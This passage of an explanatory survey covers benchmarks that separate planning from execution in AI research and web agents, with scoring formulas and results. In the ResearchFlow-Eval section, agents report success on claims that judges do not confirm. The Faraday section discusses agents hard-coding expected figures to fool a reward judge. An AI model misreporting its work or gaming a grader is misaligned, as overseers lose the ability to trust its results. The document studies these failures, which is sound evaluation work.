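where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the experiment supports the hypothesis and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. This penalises a reviewer who always assumes success, although 21 results are too few to separate models of similar skill.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *SoundnessBench*, from 1,099 machine-learning proposals that they reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR. The labels are the soundness scores that reviewers gave the papers. Those reviewers had read the full papers, so their scores may reflect the execution as well as the plan. A judge that sees only the proposal could therefore assess the plan correctly and still disagree with the label.

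*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) instead holds execution constant. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent writes and runs the code for every model. The score depends on how much compute the model needs to match the best human expert's result, so a model that needs half as much as the expert scores 2. Across eight AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

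That looks much better than the results from *TASTE*, but the tests require different skills. A judge in *TASTE* evaluates a finished proposal once, while a model in *TasteVal* can abandon a bad plan as soon as an experiment fails. The trend also depends on how the models are scored. Measured by computing saved, the best models' scores have doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Measured by the quality of the final result, their scores have doubled every 14.6 months, and Sherburn finds no acceleration.

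## Research replication: separate marks for code, runs and results

An agent that replicates a published paper doesn't need its own research idea, because the paper describes a method that has already worked. The agent's work is mostly implementation: understanding the method, writing the code and getting the experiments to run.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, tests whether agents can replicate research, using a design that later benchmarks have adopted. An agent receives one of 20 machine-learning papers from the 2024 ICML conference and writes the code for its experiments from scratch, without consulting the paper's original code. It submits a folder with a script, reproduce.sh, that should run everything. The evaluators run that script on a fresh machine so they can distinguish results the code produces from numbers the agent typed in.

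For each paper, the team and one of the paper's authors wrote a rubric in the form of a tree. The root is the requirement that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. Branches divide this into narrower requirements and end in *leaves*, which an LLM judge marks 1 or 0. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total, and the agents never see the rubrics.

### Three kinds of leaf

A *Code Development* leaf tests whether the source code appears to implement some part of the paper correctly. An *Execution* leaf tests whether running the script carried out a particular experiment. A *Result Match* leaf tests whether the outcome agrees with a finding in the paper. The judge sees different files for each type of leaf.

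| File | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source code | Yes | Yes | No |
| reproduce.sh | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log of the run | No | Yes | Yes |
| Files that the run produced | No | No | Yes |

These leaf types don't correspond to strategy, working model and execution. A Code Development leaf fails whether the agent misunderstood the method or understood it but mistyped a line. No leaf grades strategy, such as which experiments to attempt first in the time allowed.

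A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores:

$$s_{\text{parent}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose a paper presents a way to shrink an image classifier by deleting some of its connections, and reports that the classifier loses less accuracy this way than with an older method. The weights in the rubric below are invented. The branch for the new method has a weight of 2, and the branch for the older method has a weight of 1.

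| Branch | Leaf | Type | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | The code contains the deletion rule | Code | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| New method | The script shrinks the classifier and records its accuracy | Execution | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| New method | Accuracy falls by less than one point | Result | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Older method | The code contains the older rule | Code | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Older method | The script applies it and records the accuracy | Execution | 1 | 0 | 0 |
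| Older method | Accuracy falls further than with the new method | Result | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Agent A writes code for both methods that looks right, but a wrong file path stops the script before any experiment starts. It scores 2/4 on the first branch and 1/3 on the second, so its total is

$$\frac{2\times\frac{2}{4}+1\times\frac{1}{3}}{3}\approx 0.44.$$

Agent B ignores the older method but gets the new one to work, and scores (2 × 1 + 1 × 0)/3, or 0.67.

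Agent A therefore gets 44% for a replication that produced no results. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that Result Match leaves alone would be enough to define a replication, but they want scores to rise gradually as agents improve. If the file path is the only fault, 44% may be too low, since correcting one line would complete the work. If a successful run were a must-pass criterion, Agent A would get zero. Until someone fixes the path and runs the code, no one can show that either score is fair.

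The opposite shortcut, marking only the code, fails for a related reason. Correct code would run and reproduce the results, but Starace and colleagues point out that nobody can fully establish that code is correct without running it. Even a successful run can miss errors. The bakery's faulty routing script could pass Code Development and Execution leaves and fail only when someone checks its schedule against the vans' real range.

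### Scores from 2025

The agents did far better at writing code than at running it. The human row in the table gives the best of three attempts by machine-learning PhDs on three of the papers, so it is not directly comparable with the other rows.

| Replicator | Code | Execution | Results | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| o1 | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
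| o1, unable to stop before 12 hours | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| o1, unable to stop before 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| Human experts, after 48 hours | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

Nearly all of Claude's 21.0% score came from code. Claude beat the standard o1 agent overall, although o1 scored three times as high for execution. According to Starace and colleagues, the models could write multi-step plans but failed to carry them out. Most models other than Claude often stopped early, saying that they had finished or had hit a problem they couldn't solve. The evaluators allowed each script up to 12 hours, but the average script ran for 5.5 minutes.

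The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, was also least accurate on code. To test it, the team collected partial replications of five papers, marked every leaf by hand and compared the judge's marks with their own. The judge had an F1 score of 0.94 on Result Match leaves, 0.82 on Execution and 0.72 on Code Development. Random marking would score between 0.45 and 0.48.

The pattern fits the hypothesis that graders miss errors that take effort to find. The judge can grade a result leaf by comparing a finding with an output file, but it has to follow the program to grade a code leaf. If the code is too long, the judge reads only the ten files it ranks as most relevant, so it can miss a fault elsewhere. The F1 scores don't show whether its mistakes favour the agents, but the judge was least reliable on the leaves that supplied most of the points in 2025.

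### Scoring the code alone

A variant called PaperBench Code-Dev skips the run and marks only the Code Development leaves. It needs no graphics processor and cuts grading costs by about 85%. On this variant, Agent A from the example scores 100% and Agent B scores 67%, although Agent B scores higher on the full rubric.

The 2025 scores show a smaller reversal. Giving o1 36 hours instead of 12 raised its full score from 24.4% to 26.0%, because more experiments ran, but its code score fell from 43.3% to 42.4%. Both changes are small, but a code-only test would have shown no benefit from the extra day. For o1, code-only and full scores had a correlation of 0.48, so one accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

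In *DeepCode*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used the code-only variant to evaluate a system that turns papers into programs. DeepCode scored 73.5%, compared with 51.1% for PaperCoder, an earlier specialised system, and 43.3% for o1. Li and colleagues describe this as surpassing human experts, citing a human score of 72.4% for code alone. The same experts scored 20.4% for execution and 8.9% for results, but DeepCode has no scores for either.

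DeepCode runs its programs in a sandbox and repairs errors before it submits them, so its code may well work. Li and colleagues list programs that look plausible but don't run as one of the four main problems in the field. Their test could not measure how well DeepCode solves this problem, because the judge only read the code.

### Runs that reach the wrong result

OpenAI's system card for its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex still lists a ten-paper version of PaperBench. More recent scores come from *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a similar test in other sciences. It had agents reproduce key experiments from 93 papers in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics, with the simulators that researchers in those fields use. Evidence earns marks only if a fresh run regenerates it. In the three-part rubric, *Modeling* covers the scientific assumptions and settings, *Execution* covers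 the simulation, and *Validation* covers whether the results support the paper's claim.

The ten agents averaged 62.7% for modelling, 61.8% for execution and 42.9% for validation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 59.1%, but it passed the 90% mark for full reproduction on only 13 of the 93 tasks. On 71 tasks, no agent passed that mark.

Agents appear to have less trouble getting experiments to run than they did in 2025, though *PaperBenchX* also gives them more help, including a detailed specification and a starter folder. Many runs now finish but produce the wrong answer. On a task about a component that couples light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for execution but 41.9% for validation. Of the 304 attempts that scored at least 80% for both modelling and execution, only 53 counted as full reproductions.

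### Planning and execution in one project

Replication leaves little room to measure planning, since the paper supplies the method. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchFlow-Eval*, withhold the paper and have agents carry out the whole project. In the main task, an agent receives a research brief and data, and must build a program that infers movement from brain recordings even when the recorded neurons change between sessions. It works through seven stages, from a literature review to a finished paper. An LLM judge rates each stage against a rubric derived from the hidden paper, and the overall score is

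$$S=0.3P+0.5E+0.2A,$$

where *P* is design and planning, *E* is experimental execution and *A* is analysis and writing. Execution gets half the weight because it is the stage that tests the project's claims. It is the plain average of four marks: building the parts of the program, running the experiments, the quality of the results, and how far the agent took each claim.

Across nine systems, each with two runs and two judges, the average score out of 100 was 60.9 for planning, 42.2 for execution, and 45.7 for analysis and writing. Within execution, building the program averaged 56.8 and the quality of results only 26.8. Jiang and colleagues call the difference between planning and execution the "execution gap". It resembles the drop in scores for the LLM research ideas after people carried them out. With GPT-5.5, DeepScientist, a system designed for research, scored about 59 for planning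 and 21 for execution. OpenAI's general coding agent Codex, using the same model, scored about 56 for planning and 41 for execution.

The judge also decided whether each system met the success criteria for ten required claims. In the first run, it counted 14 of 90 claims as met, and a second judge counted 5. The agents' own reports were unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported success on eight claims, but the first judge confirmed only three and four, respectively. Kimi Code, by contrast, reported two successes, and the first judge counted three.

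Part of this gap comes from the design of the test. The systems wrote their own claims without seeing the success criteria for the required claims. One criterion concerned accuracy when only 20% of the neurons remain, but GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program with 70% remaining and reported success. The judge marked the claim as unmet under execution, although choosing which condition to test is part of planning. In one of the plainer failures, GPT-5.6 Sol claimed to decode movement better than existing methods, but for one of the three subjects its program did worse than a baseline it had chosen itself.

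Jiang and colleagues also ran three systems one stage at a time, giving each stage the paper's version of all earlier stages. The execution stage's inputs included the required claims with their criteria, the method and the experiment plan. The table shows averages across both runs and both judges, and its planning scores were calculated from the published stage scores.

| System | Planning, own inputs | Execution, own inputs | Planning, paper's inputs | Execution, paper's inputs |
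|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 55.7 | 40.5 | 77.2 | 60.1 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 69.2 | 52.5 | 72.6 | 83.9 |
| Kimi Code with K3 | 64.2 | 57.9 | 72.9 | 76.8 |

When given the paper's plan and criteria, two of the three systems scored higher for execution than for planning. Most of the improvement came from better results and more complete claims rather than from running code more successfully. So a low execution score in the full project is weak evidence that an agent can't carry out experiments. It may have carried out the wrong ones, or ones the hidden criteria didn't ask for. Codex still had a 17-point gap, so better inputs don't explain everything.

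The separate scores also don't always distinguish a coding slip from a modelling error. AutoResearchClaw, another research system, broke down at the same stage in both runs. The first failed because the code lacked an import, a line that loads other code, and the second because the system had misidentified the dataset. Both runs got zero for the quality of results, analysis and writing, and their overall scores averaged 20 and 23.

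The judges' ratings are also sometimes inconsistent. Claude Opus 5 gave GPT-6 Astra's second run full marks for the quality of results and for completing all ten claims, but ruled that only three claims had met their criteria. Its scale reserves full marks for claims that meet their criteria. Applying that scale would lower the overall score from 92.3 to at most 88. The other judge gave the same run 63.5. The rulings on whether claims met their criteria don't affect the overall score, so the scoring doesn't correct the contradiction.

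A second project, on forecasting time series, produced a similar gap, with 66.9 for planning and 41.8 for execution. Together, eight systems met 25 of 88 claims, but one system met 11 of those 25. These figures come from one run and one judge.

### Hidden rubrics as a training reward

If rubric scores also serve as training rewards, an agent learns whatever earns marks, including ways to fool the judge. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* when they trained Faraday, an agent that replicates figures from papers. Faraday is a fairly small model that directs a larger coding agent. For each task, it gets a paper with one results figure removed and has an hour and a share of one graphics processor to reproduce that figure.

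The obvious reward would be similarity to the original figure, but that would penalise some honest work and reward some cheating. Many of the original experiments are too large for an hour, so a faithful smaller version may produce a different-looking plot. An agent can also draw the expected curve without running the experiment behind it. The judge therefore marks five things from 0 to 1 and averages them:

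- how closely the figure resembles the original
- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment implements what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing time
- whether it followed instructions and avoided cheating

Suppose one agent hard-codes a perfect copy of the curve and scores 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, for an average of 0.4. Another runs a small but faithful experiment and scores 0.6, 0.8, 1, 0.8 and 1, for an average of 0.84. A reward based only on visual similarity, the first score, would rank the first agent higher, by 1 to 0.6. The average correctly ranks the second agent higher, but the fake still gets 0.4 because no criterion is must-pass.

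In one example from Falck and colleagues, the original paper reports that an agent playing Minecraft learned skills by exploring and then used them on new tasks. Claude's best attempt included a ready-made library of skills, some of which solved the target tasks, so it never tested whether learned skills transfer. Its code could work perfectly and still leave out the mechanism that the figure was about. Faraday, by contrast, ran the learning phase first.

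Training has four main steps.

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the original figure, which keeps the rubric focused on the paper's claims rather than on details such as axis ranges. Faraday never sees the rubric, so it can't tailor its work to the criteria.
2. Faraday attempts each task eight times.
3. A coding agent based on GPT-5.5 judges each attempt three times. It can read the trace, inspect and rerun the code, and compare the result with the original figure. The three scores are averaged to reduce noise.
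4. Training makes Faraday more likely to repeat what it did in the better attempts. The judge also estimates how much each step contributed, and the steps with the most credit have the largest effect.

The judge is more consistent than accurate. Falck and colleagues compared rankings using *Kendall's tau*, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.66 between two sets of the judge's rankings and 0.30 between two people's rankings. Between the judge and people it was 0.19, slightly better than the 0.15 for a simpler judge that had no task-specific rubric. Without ties, a tau of 0.19 means ordering about 60% of pairs the same way. These were hard cases, because the team had picked the tasks on which the two judges disagreed most, but even so, Faraday could learn the judge's preferences instead of good practice.

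That matters for the main results, which come from the same kind of judge used to train the agent. Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks it had trained on and 60% of new tasks from other sciences. Human experts preferred Faraday's work to the other two models' in 29 of 41 comparisons, but the team had chosen cases in which the judge had already scored Faraday much higher. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons don't show that people would prefer Faraday's work on average.

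## Web tasks: supplying a correct plan to test execution alone

When Jiang and colleagues gave research agents the original paper's plan, the agents' execution scores rose sharply. This was a *replacement experiment*, in which researchers swap one part of an agent's work for a better version, keep the rest and measure what changes. Rerunning the agent with a different plan tests whether it would have succeeded with that plan, which someone reading a trace has to guess.

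Suppose researchers gave the bakery's agent a correct list of steps for planning the morning rounds. If it misread the vans' range again, the schedule would still fail, which would show that a better plan was not enough.

### Human plans for 104 web tasks

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, ran this kind of experiment on the 104 test tasks of Mind2Web-Live, which agents carry out on real websites. Each task comes with *key nodes*, the intermediate points that human experts consider essential to completing it. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, turned the key nodes into plans, and the researchers corrected steps that were incomplete, badly phrased or too specific. The finished plans average three subgoals.

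Each run has up to four stages.

1. The LLM writes a plan, or receives the human one.
2. For each subgoal, it chooses actions such as clicking a link or filling in a form. It sees the page as text, without images.
3. An LLM judge carries out a *postcondition check*, deciding from the page and the action history whether the agent has achieved the subgoal. If not, the agent tries again.
4. If the agent keeps failing, it may *replan* once, either continuing from the last completed subgoal or starting again.

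Aghzal and colleagues measure planning by comparing the LLM's plan with the human plan. For execution, they report the share of subgoals completed, the share of plans with every subgoal completed, and task success. An LLM judge decides task success from the action history and the final page. They measure replanning by how these results change after the new plan.

The LLM wrote some plans in ordinary language and others in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal language for specifying what must be true before each action and what the action changes. A PDDL step might be (filter_by_price "low").

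### Matching a human plan

The table shows how GPT-5 nano's plans compared with the human ones.

| | Ordinary language | PDDL |
|---|---|---|
| Human steps with an exact match | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Human steps split into several | 29.5% | 22.7% |
| Human steps partly covered | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| Human steps missing | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| LLM steps with no human counterpart | 29.4% | 15.4% |

Exact matches and split steps together make up about 90% of the human steps in both formats, so PDDL has more exact matches mostly because it splits fewer steps rather than covering more of the task. Its clearer advantage is that it produces about half as many extra steps.

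A split step isn't necessarily a fault. Aghzal and colleagues report that 68% of the splits in ordinary-language plans and 73% of those in PDDL plans let the agent complete a subgoal it could not complete before.

The human plan is also only one way to do the task, and not always the best. One task asks for the deals available at Great Escape, a Six Flags amusement park. The human plan is to open the park's page and go to its ticket store. The PDDL plan is to open the deals section, select the park and extract the deals, which follows the request more closely. In another task, the human step selects Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015, while both LLM plans select cars made before 2015. Their shared wording suggests that the task said "before 2015" and that 1992 came from the website's filter, so a plan could lose marks for leaving out a detail the task didn't ask for.

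A match with a human's actions can be just as misleading. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, recorded how people completed 794 tasks in WebArena, a set of working copies of websites. They then calculated the share of human steps that an agent also carried out. An agent that chose one action at a time matched 82% of the human steps, while one that planned everything in advance matched 58%. Yet their success rates were nearly the same, at 38.4% and 36.3%. Even on the tasks it completed, the agent with the advance plan matched only 63% of the human steps. (The results table appears to have its column headings swapped, so these figures follow the abstract.)

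The agent that chose one action at a time shows the opposite problem. It followed most of the human path but still failed most tasks. Missing a single step can be enough to fail. *Agent Planning Benchmark* allows for valid alternatives by telling its judge not to count a departure from the reference path as a logic error if the plan is feasible and meets the constraints.

### Success with the human plan

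Aghzal and colleagues gave human plans to an agent running GPT-5 nano, which completed every subgoal in 38.5% of plans and succeeded on 36.4% of tasks. Human plans worked better than LLM-generated plans in ordinary language, but only slightly better than LLM-generated plans in PDDL. Because of this small difference and the high failure rate even with human plans, Aghzal and colleagues call execution the main bottleneck.

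The traces contain many execution failures. About 34% of all actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of attempts to go directly to a web address led to a page that didn't exist. In the Great Escape task, the agent opened the deals for a different park, Great Adventure, and then failed three times to choose Great Escape from a menu.

Some of these failures depend on the tools as well as the language model. When the agent had to write out each action and its target, 34% of its actions were invalid, compared with 2% when it chose from a numbered list of possible actions.

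"Execution" here also includes understanding the page. In one run, the agent had to filter by the Safety department but clicked a button labelled "Safety", which led to a page about the company's safety practices. The agent clicked accurately but had misunderstood what the button did, which is a modelling error. Supplying a plan therefore tests the whole implementation and can't distinguish a misunderstood page from a badly chosen action.

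The LLM judge adds uncertainty. Aghzal and colleagues agreed with it on 43 of 50 sampled final verdicts and 41 of 50 sampled postcondition checks. If the judge were wrong on 14% of all tasks, always in the same direction, the true success rate could be as low as about 22% or as high as about 50%. Even at the high end, about half the tasks would fail with the human plan, so the main conclusion would still hold.

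The plan completion rate is less reliable because it depends on several verdicts in a row. A judge that is right 82% of the time on each of three subgoals, independently, is right on all three only 55% of the time. Its mistakes also affect the run, because a wrong "yes" sends the agent on too early and a wrong "no" makes it repeat finished work.

Aghzal and colleagues tested only small, cheap models from 2025. When given human plans, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 29.2% of tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3%. Gemini's own plans had about as many exact matches as GPT-5 nano's (61.4% in ordinary language and 64.3% in PDDL), but its success rate with the human plan was less than half of GPT-5 nano's. Models with similar plan scores can therefore differ greatly in implementation. Stronger models may fail far fewer tasks because of errors with clicks and menus.

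After one round of replanning, exact matches fell from 67.7% to 59.0% for PDDL, and missing steps rose from 2.2% to 14.5%, yet the agents completed more subgoals and more tasks. Part of the fall in matches may be an artefact. An agent that keeps its original plan is instructed to list only the remaining steps, so comparing that list with the full human plan would count the completed steps as missing. The higher success rate may come from the better-informed plan, the second attempt that replanning allows, or both.

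### Improving the plan for the same executor

Researchers can also have the agent revise its plan instead of replacing it with a human one. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote a plan, received a critique from Gemini 3 Pro and revised the plan. The same executor then ran both versions.

On ToolSandbox, a test of tool use, the revised plans raised scores by 3.4 to 5.5 points out of 100. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, they raised the average reward by 0.03 to 0.07. The plans themselves appeared to improve much more, with the share judged correct on τ²-bench rising by 30 to 40 percentage points. Either the executors failed to turn most of that improvement into better results, or the plan scores overstated it because the agents had revised their plans to satisfy the same kind of critique used to score them.

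Small differences like these are easier to trust when the executor behaves consistently. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), which compares forms of plan on WebArena, the executor runs with its randomness setting at zero. At a higher setting, a lucky action could be mistaken for the benefit of a better plan.

### Plans that agents declare but don't follow

An executor can also fail by ignoring the plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, call this the *plan declaration–execution gap*. They had an LLM choose one of four planning patterns and write a plan, then gave the plan to a generic executor that picks one action at a time. The executor could read the plan but didn't have to follow it.

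A program checked whether the agent had carried out every checkable step in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. On household, software and Mind2Web tasks, agents kept to the plan in 12 to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the type of task. The abstract reports 22 to 45%, which omits one model's result on software tasks. On WebArena, agents kept to the plan in 42 to 68% of runs.

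On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 followed longer plans less often, keeping to 39% of plans with four or five steps but only 10% of those with eight to ten. Much of this decline arises because a plan counts as followed only if the agent carries out every step. An agent with the same 80% chance of carrying out each step would complete 33% of five-step plans and 13% of nine-step plans.

It is also hard to judge whether an agent followed its plan. Two people who checked 100 household runs agreed on 71 of them, and their agreement beyond chance was low (a kappa of 0.35). Agreement between the program and each person was similar, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34.

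Oota and colleagues then replaced the generic executor with one built for each pattern:

- *Predefined* follows a fixed list of steps.
- *Sequential* revises the remaining steps after each one.
- *Hierarchical* hands subgoals to separate workers.
- *Search* tries up to four rival plans, each from a fresh start, and has an LLM judge pick the best run.

In their headline result, matched executors raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 0.48 to 0.92 on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 0.36 to 0.44 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Those figures use whichever pattern did best on each benchmark rather than the pattern the LLM chose, and the table shows the two separately.

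| DeepSeek-V4's success rate | No plan | Plan with generic executor | Chosen pattern with matched executor | Best single pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.440 | 0.480 | 0.721 | 0.918 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.384 | 0.360 | 0.415 | 0.442 |
| WebArena | 0.455 | 0.472 | 0.460 | 0.580 |
| Mind2Web | 0.058 | 0.038 | 0.051 | 0.057 |

When the LLM chose the pattern itself, the gain on ALFWorld was 0.24 instead of 0.44. On WebArena, the matched executors did slightly worse than the generic one. On Mind2Web, no planning method beat having no plan. The other two LLMs did gain on WebArena, Qwen3.6 from 0.34 to 0.40 and Gemma 4 from 0.30 to 0.43.

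The best result on ALFWorld also benefits from extra attempts, because *Search* ran about three plans per task. When Oota and colleagues ran the agent three times with no plan and had the same kind of judge pick the best run, success rose from 0.44 to only 0.53. *Hierarchical*, which doesn't try alternative plans, reached 0.84. Repeated attempts therefore explain only a small part of the gain. But matched executors also write their own plans, so the experiment changes both the plan and its execution.

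The LLMs were poor at choosing a pattern. Randomly shuffling each LLM's choices among the tasks would have produced about the same success rate, so there was no sign that the choices suited particular tasks. An LLM judge's scores for the plans also barely correlated with success.

The small apparent gain from choosing better patterns may come from repeated attempts. If DeepSeek-V4 had always used a pattern that worked on the task, where one existed, its success rate on ALFWorld would have been 0.953, but that figure counts a task as solved if any of four runs succeeded. Running *Search* three times and counting any success gave 0.978.

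### Code written from a fixed plan

Execution is easier to isolate when the plan leaves little to interpret and a program checks the result. In *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*, Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested a Google agent that answers questions such as "Am I getting more fit recently?" using data from wearable devices. The agent writes an analysis plan, which might use average daily steps and resting heart rate to represent fitness. It then writes code to carry out the plan.

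An LLM judge scored the plans against a 26-item rubric written with data scientists. The agent averaged 75.6%, while its underlying model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 53.7% on its own. Scores improved most on checking whether there was enough data to support a conclusion, from 5.3% to 66.5%.

To test the code separately, data scientists turned each of 25 highly rated plans into a precise program specification and wrote 173 tests for the programs. The agent and Gemini alone worked from the same specifications, so differences in planning could not affect the comparison. On the first attempt, the agent's code passed 75.5% of the tests and Gemini's passed 58.4%. With up to five attempts, the agent's code passed 79.0%.

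These specifications define most of the working model in advance, including what to calculate and return, so the test comes closer to measuring execution alone than the web experiment does. The disadvantage is that Heydari and colleagues learned little about how the agent handles its own weaker plans, where a vague step could lead to faulty code.

Multiplying the two percentages would not estimate how often the agent answers correctly, because one is an average of rubric points, the other is the share of tests passed, and a single failed test may mean the user gets a wrong answer.

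### Dividing the blame between planning and execution

Giving an agent a correct plan shows how much the plan matters at the agent's current level of execution, but the plan might matter more if execution were better. Measuring this takes four sets of runs, which combine the agent's own plan or the correct plan with current or improved execution.

| Success rate | Agent's execution | Expert execution |
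|---|---|---|
| Agent's plan | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Correct plan | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Supplying both a correct plan and expert execution raises success by 0.55. If researchers supply the plan first, it adds 0.10 and expert execution adds 0.45. If they supply expert execution first, it adds 0.30 and the plan adds 0.25. Planning therefore accounts for either 18% or 45% of the lost success, depending on the order.

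The reason is that some tasks need both replacements. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and a replacement never spoils a task that the agent already completes. A correct plan alone fixes 10 failed tasks and expert execution alone fixes 30, but the two together fix 55. At least 15 tasks must therefore need both replacements, and there is no single correct way to divide those failures between planning and execution.

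One convention is to average over the two orders:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{planning}&=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.50-0.40)+(0.95-0.70)\big]=0.175,\\ \text{execution}&=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.70-0.40)+(0.95-0.50)\big]=0.375.\end{aligned}$$

These averages are *Shapley values*, which game theory uses to divide a group's winnings among its members. They add up to the full 0.55 and split the extra benefit of combining the two replacements equally between them. A developer who can improve only one part is better off comparing 0.10 with 0.30, the gains available from the agent's current state, than using the averages.

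Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, apply this method to agents with four parts: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They start with a small model, Llama 3 8B, in every part, then substitute a stronger model in all 16 possible combinations. If $N$ is the set of $n$ parts and $v(S)$ is the success rate when the stronger model handles the parts in $S$, the value of part $i$ is

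$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the gain from upgrading part $i$ once the parts in $S$ have been upgraded, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those parts come before $i$. The result depends on the starting point. Yang and colleagues measure the benefit of planning with a stronger model, not the benefit of a correct plan.

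Adding a planning component can even lower an agent's score. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports results for a small model with all 32 combinations of five optional components. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, adding planning lowered accuracy by 0.029 on average (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.055). On 100 school mathematics problems, the agent scored 0.43 with tools, reasoning and reflection, but only 0.24 when it also had planning and memory. The model wrote its own plans in these tests, so the results don't show that a correct plan would lower scores.

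The main comparison by Aghzal and colleagues covers only the left-hand column of the two-by-two table, where the agent carries out both plans itself. In the invented example, a correct plan adds 0.10 in that column but would add 0.25 for an agent with expert execution. A small benefit from human plans in 2025 models is therefore weak evidence that planning will matter little in agents that use websites well.

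The right-hand column is harder to measure because an expert has to carry out the agent's plan without improving it. In the study by Si and colleagues, researchers repaired some of the LLM's proposals.

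## ARC-AGI-3 games: sensible plans built on false rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Unlike web agents, which know what they have to achieve, an agent in these games has to discover both the rules and the goal by playing. It can plan sensibly and still fail because its plan is based on false rules.

On each turn, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random play sometimes wins it, and later levels combine its rules with new ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, lists four abilities the games test: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. *Schema* (2026), which describes an agent for these games, counts 25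 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official tests and 55 private ones for a competition.

### One score for four abilities

The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs. Thinking and running code are free. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among first-time players. If the baseline for level *l* is $h_l$ and the agent takes $a_l$ actions, its score for that level is

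$$S_l=\min\{r_l^{2},\ 1.15\},\qquad\text{where } r_l=h_l/a_l.$$

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets a quarter of the marks. Later levels count for more. If the agent completes the first *k* of *n* levels, its score for the game is

$$E=\frac{\min\left(\sum_{l=1}^{k} l,\ \sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}.$$

Suppose a game has six levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions. An agent completes level 1 in 10 actions and level 2 in 20, then gets stuck. It scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25)/21, or 7.1%.

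That number doesn't show why level 2 took 20 actions. The agent may have spent 10 of them learning a rule and 10 using it, or known the rule from the start and taken a detour. Level 3 adds nothing to the score whether the agent believed a false rule, had no plan or clicked in the wrong place.

### What 160 replays showed

In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 for these causes. The team wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Opus 4.7 0.18%.

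In the most common failure, the model noticed what an action did but drew the wrong general rule from it. In a game called cn04, Opus discovered by step 23 that it could rotate a shape and then place it, which was the right way to interact with the game. But it inferred that whole shapes had to overlap, and by step 60 it was also mistaking changes in the top row for progress. Its moves made sense under those rules, but it scored 0%.

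In ka59, a lucky win reinforced a false theory. Opus wrongly believed that a click teleported the active character, but level 1 was forgiving enough that it still won in 37 actions. Level 2 required matching shapes and pushing them. Opus instead extended its theory to "click each target to fill it" and never recovered. The run scored 2.04%, more than the run on cn04, although both relied on false rules.

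ARC Prize's categories don't exactly match this report's layers. For example, ARC Prize groups cn04 with cd82, where Opus saw that one action rotated a container and another dipped it in paint but never combined the two to reproduce the target pattern. That failure looks more like a missing plan than a false rule.

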